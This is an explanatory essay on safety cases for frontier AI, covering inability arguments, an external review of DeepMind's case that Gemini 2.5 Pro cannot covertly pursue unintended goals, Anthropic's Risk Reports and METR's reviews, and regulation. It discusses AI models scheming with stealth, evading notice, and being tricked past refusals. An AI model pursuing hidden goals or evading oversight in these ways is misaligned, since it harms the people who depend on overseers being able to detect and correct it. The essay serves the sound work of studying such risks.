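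Inability arguments have a weakness even while models remain below the thresholds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a test may only have needed a better prompt. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers train the model on the dangerous task and show that it still fails. Goemans and colleagues add that conservative thresholds can leave room for abilities the testers missed. Both measures make the inference safer, but neither proves that the model lacks the ability.

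In cybersecurity, the predicted change came in 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. An inability argument fails at that point because it requires the developer to show that the model lacks the capability. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

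OpenAI released the model two days later, as it reported in *Safety overview* (2026). Its justification combined control with trustworthiness. OpenAI restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, monitored use, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests and respect restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

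That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards are good enough. The remaining 8.5% could be almost harmless if other safeguards catch those requests, or very dangerous if a determined attacker can keep trying. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it didn't state a limit on that risk, so a reader can't tell what refusal rate would have been too low.

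Because of its model's capabilities, Anthropic released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Although the underlying model is the same, the two releases would need different safety cases, one based mainly on the safeguards and the other on the choice of partners.

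Companies have continued to make inability claims in other areas. Also in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, partly because the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers.

### An outside review of a real case

Google DeepMind has published a full inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasons that a model would need stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that, according to its tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have these abilities to the necessary degree.

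Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe an outside review of the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing each other. They then checked its scope and logic, drew up their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's conclusion. DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

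Many of the problems the reviewers found were in the parts a developer should write first. The case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls products such as Search and Android. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory it might have when deployed. They weren't sure whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had written it purely as research.

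DeepMind also didn't define "severe harm" in the case. Elsewhere it had described such harm as enough to "significantly harm humanity" and said that society should judge what qualifies. Barrett and colleagues agree that there is no consensus but hold that the developer must still say what its case covers. To assess the case, they had to write part of its claim themselves, defining severe harm as a single incident that causes over $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

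DeepMind gave little evidence for a central premise, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It inferred from this premise that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional abilities to cause such harm. DeepMind labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph comparing the model to human employees. As counterexamples, they cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers, and a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

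The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, since the Knight Capital loss falls well short of the reviewers' $1 billion mark. Both examples show that ordinary oversight can let through a single disastrous change, so a one-paragraph analogy is inadequate. Because both were accidents, they don't show that an employee could do such damage on purpose and escape notice.

The reviewers rated the tests somewhat higher. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use. The cyber template has the same gap, since a model that does badly at an exercise may still be able to help with an attack.

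Barrett and colleagues applied the standard they thought right for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the case only as research. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and some of its weaknesses unusually clearly, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. But DeepMind could have fixed several of the gaps without any scientific advance, for example by saying who would use the model and how much harm counted as severe before running any tests.

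### Hazards and the life of a system

Specialists in older safety-critical industries have a broader complaint about AI safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York say that AI researchers have borrowed the term without much of the practice behind it. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and rely on testers having found nothing too dangerous.

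This criticism applies only partly to the GovAI paper. Buhl and colleagues tell developers to begin the case while planning a training run and to use the draft to choose safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. After release, the developer should track whether the case's assumptions still hold. If the case relies on the model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, for example, the developer should measure the actual share. The developer should update the case at regular intervals or when something important changes, such as when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper "briefly" discusses these steps.

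The sketch only partly follows that advice. None of its evidence concerns a decision made during training. It mentions fine-tuning on human feedback as a fact about the system, without explaining what danger the developer meant to reduce or how much remained. A developer who copied the sketch could produce the sort of case that Feakins and colleagues object to, though following the paper's advice on updating would avoid much of the problem.

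Their criticism of hazard analysis is harder to answer. In established practice, engineers first identify the events that could cause harm, then try to eliminate each one, reduce the risk of those they can't eliminate, and record who accepted the remaining risk. AI developers more often start from a list of worrying capabilities. Buhl and colleagues include a risk identification report in their evidence, but they don't explain how to produce a good one. They say many known techniques are hard to apply to opaque systems with so many uses.

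Feakins and colleagues don't fully solve this problem either. Their example starts with two hazards already prominent in AI research, deceptive behaviour by models and help with weapons of mass destruction, and they concede that it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. Their method would add a record of each decision about a hazard once someone has named it. It would help with the invented framework that left out chemical weapons only if someone thought to list them.

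## Reviewing safety cases in companies and by regulators

The people who write a safety case have often spent months building the system it covers, and many of them want to release it. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose that a designated team in the company writes the case and a separate team has to approve it before it goes to the leadership, who decide whether to train or release the system. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute, outlines much the same process, with a red team as the reviewer. Both the red team and the decision-maker can send the case back with criticism.

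### Independence and expertise

Buhl and colleagues describe a trade-off between expertise and independence in choosing who reviews a safety case. The engineer who built a misuse filter knows where it is weakest but may be reluctant to conclude that it isn't good enough, while a member of an ethics board has less at stake but may never have run an evaluation and may work for the company only a few days a year. Buhl and colleagues don't resolve this trade-off, beyond advising companies to have different parts of the organisation write, review and stress-test the safety case. One sensible division would be for the safety team to check the evidence and the board to check whether it supports the decision, because spotting a gap in an argument usually takes less technical knowledge than spotting a flaw in a test.

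Outsiders can help with part or all of a safety case. An auditor might supply evidence, such as a report on the company's governance, and a specialist might rerun a single evaluation. An independent organisation might review the whole case for the board, which is more valuable but slow. The outside review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months.

Buhl and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Clymer and colleagues for a "risk case", in which a third party argues that the system is unsafe. A regulator would read it alongside the developer's safety case. Writing a risk case requires looking for what the developer left out, which a reviewer who reads only the safety case tends not to do beyond checking its claims. But the third party needs nearly as much access to the model as the developer has. A weak risk case is also little evidence that the system is safe, since its writers may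 have run out of time, so the burden of proof should stay with the developer.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All fourteen people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

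Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for thirty years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, and missed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a hot air duct. BAE Systems left about 40% of its listed hazards marked "open", and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work anyway.

The Nimrod programme formally had the structure that Buhl and colleagues recommend, with a safety case writer, an independent reviewer and a customer who made the decision. They cite the Nimrod inquiry as evidence that errors and confirmation bias can badly distort safety cases unless the reviewer is capable. A risk case might have helped, because its writer would have been looking for a way the aircraft could catch fire. People assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years. An AI company that has released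 ten models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption about the eleventh, based on much less experience.

### Rules or safety cases

A regulator can tell developers exactly what to do, or let them choose their methods and make them argue that the result is safe enough. British regulators use safety cases for nuclear plants, for example, and must approve one before granting a licence. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches:

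| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Go out of date and are slow to change | Developers use whatever methods suit the system |
| Responsibility | The regulator works out what good practice is | The developer works it out and must justify it |
| Consistency | The same test for everyone | Depends on the reviewer's judgement |
| Cost | Costly to write and update, cheap to check | Cheaper to set up, costly to write and review |
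| Public scrutiny | Public and fairly short | Often long, technical and partly secret |
| Gaming | Companies can exploit loopholes | A poor case may persuade a reviewer |
| Capture | Lobbyists can target the rule-making | Reviewers can do favours, and may depend on industry for expertise |

If a rule requires ten biology tests, a company has no legal reason to run an eleventh, even if its engineers suspect that the ten miss something. If the company had to make a safety case instead, that suspicion would be a gap in its argument that the model is safe. But two reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and a rejection would then be hard to defend to the company.

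Buhl and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general, and they think the two can be combined. A regulator could set rules for well-understood risks or require particular safeguards, and ask for a safety case to cover the rest.

### Whether the conditions hold in 2026

The papers favour safety cases because, in their view, frontier AI meets most of the conditions that suit this approach. One condition is that nobody can confidently specify the right rules or change them quickly. Anthropic, for example, has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026, and conceded in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company can fix such wording in weeks, but a legislature would usually take much longer.

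Developers also still know far more about their models than regulators do, partly because they use some models internally without releasing them. In 2024, the least certain condition was that the activity be high-risk, and Buhl and colleagues said only that high risk was difficult to rule out. This condition is easier to defend now that OpenAI has found that Astra met its threshold for "critical" cyber capabilities, though that finding is little evidence about other kinds of catastrophe.

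The last conditions are that there are few developers and that they can afford the cost. The SaferAI review covered only twelve companies, and four person-months of reviewing is a trivial expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. These conditions may not last, because developers outside the leading group will eventually build systems as capable as today's best.

These conditions leave out whether the regulator can tell a good safety case from a bad one. Buhl and colleagues mention regulators' capacity in a footnote and say it favours neither rules nor safety cases, since regulators need it to write the former and to enforce the latter. That seems too neutral, because a regulator can borrow experts for a year to write a rule, but with safety cases it needs reviewers for every major release, often at short notice.

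### Starting without enforcement

The main objection to Buhl and colleagues' proposal is that regulators may lack the skill to review safety cases. Companies pay AI specialists far more than governments usually do, and a regulator that couldn't follow the argument might approve any case that looked thorough. Buhl and colleagues agree that capable review will be among the most important factors in using safety cases well, but they reply that a regulator doesn't need this skill at the outset because it would learn by reviewing cases.

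"Safety cases for frontier AI" suggests that regulators begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases. Regulators would not yet have the power to block a release or punish a weak case. The review body would give advice at first and gain the power to make decisions later. Governments would expand enforcement only if evidence emerged that future models posed serious risks. As frontier models advanced, regulators could turn the best practices from early safety cases into precise rules for later models of similar capability. Smaller companies could follow these rules instead of writing a full safety case, which would also help regulators deal with the growing number of developers.

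This answers the objection for the first stage, when a bad review does little harm. It is less convincing for the later stages, because regulators may not learn as fast as models improve. Buhl and colleagues recommend higher salaries, written guidance for reviewers and government funding for outside auditors, and they warn decision-makers not to rely heavily on safety cases until reviewers are competent. A regulator that followed this advice could still have to judge a dangerous model with only a few years of practice.

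### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to write an "affirmative case" once a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. This document would explain how the company had reduced the risks of models pursuing misaligned goals, so it was a safety case under another name. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

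Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy now recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety at certain capability levels, but Anthropic doesn't commit to doing so alone. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic keeps the obligation only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, in which case it would delay development until it could make the argument.

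Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, whatever its competitors do. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July, it must describe how its models could cause catastrophe, the evidence about their capabilities and behaviour, and its safeguards. It must also assess, in absolute terms, the remaining risk from each threat and explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk. If its decision to proceed depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors.

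Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 closely resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It gives four separate lines of support for the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Another claim is that the list of threats is sufficient, which is the sort of completeness claim that Goemans and colleagues' template requires. The report also includes a section on limitations and a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and can hardly count as an independent reviewer.

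The biggest difference is that a Risk Report doesn't have to conclude that anything is safe. Anthropic could report that the risk is high and proceed because it thinks the benefits justify the risk, whereas a safety case with that conclusion would have failed. A Risk Report also covers many models at a given date, and Anthropic doesn't publish one with each release. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the full report may come months after the decision to release.

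### When outsiders must review them

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, for instance because AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Since April the trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive almost everything unredacted. But the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision, not the reviewers, who may get the report only afterward.

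Williams and Freund assessed these changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which they wrote in their own names for GovAI's research blog. Freund worked on both 2024 papers under the name Schuett. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had also dropped its implied commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable. They thought this made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and partly because the reports cover internal models and explain why the company went ahead.

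They still worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic says that no well-established organisations do this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, which would show that there is demand.

Anthropic has sought more reviews than it had to. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the February report's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The finding about the model's capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded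 it. Without a reviewer, readers would have had no way of knowing how weak the report's argument for its correct conclusion was.

Reviewers' access has varied a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers with only the report can test its reasoning but not its facts, some of which can matter a great deal. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and it downgraded its February verdict. An outsider reading the February report could hardly have discovered that the filters were off.

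### The August report and the factor of two

For the report's section on automated research, METR had much deeper access, including a private version of the report. It published its findings on 5 November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that the report had understated how much AI was speeding up research.

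*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

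The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. But Anthropic set its threshold at 2, and crossing it can make outside review compulsory. That gives the company a reason to prefer the lower figure, much as any fixed limit creates an incentive to underestimate risk. Anthropic need not have acted in bad faith, since "not yet" was consistent with its central estimate, but its public wording left out the uncertainty.

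METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public parts that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Outside review should therefore become compulsory for heavily redacted reports, although Anthropic could still argue that no current model is "highly capable".

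### What the law requires

The European Union has come closer to requiring safety cases. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) must define measurable levels of risk for each severe threat and justify which levels they accept. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also send the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. Companies usually need outside evaluators too, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

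Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a company can define its risk levels by capabilities alone, so it could comply without stating a probability of harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the AI Act in another way. The Act as adopted gave the European Commission the power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public may learn little from the reports, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary.

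California's approach is closer to the information-sharing stage that Buhl and colleagues propose. Its law SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, which Williams and Freund consider broadly consistent with Anthropic's Risk Reports. At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

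### Whether safety cases deserve priority

Experts in older industries disagree about how well safety cases work. Critics, including the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that they give false assurance because an adequate case is so hard to write or review. Most practitioners consider them effective, but they aren't neutral, since they write safety cases for a living. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence either way. Such evidence is hard to collect because the accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare with or without them.

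Even supporters don't think safety cases are ready to be relied on heavily. The AI Security Institute's researchers wrote that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases" for frontier systems, partly because nobody knows how to word the top-level claim or measure confidence in the argument. They want developers to write rough ones anyway, to find out what is missing. Buhl and colleagues agree that developers shouldn't wait, but warn that using safety cases may be inadvisable if these problems persist. Someone could accept safety cases as a research exercise and still oppose licensing models on the basis of them.

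Others put more emphasis on access than on documents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that US law require risk assessments, testing and audits, and also evaluators who work inside the companies with access like employees'. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the company has begun working with such evaluators. METR's experience supports this emphasis, since a better-organised public report would not have revealed what the private one contained. But METR could identify the discrepancy precisely only because Anthropic had written down its estimate and its doubts about that estimate.
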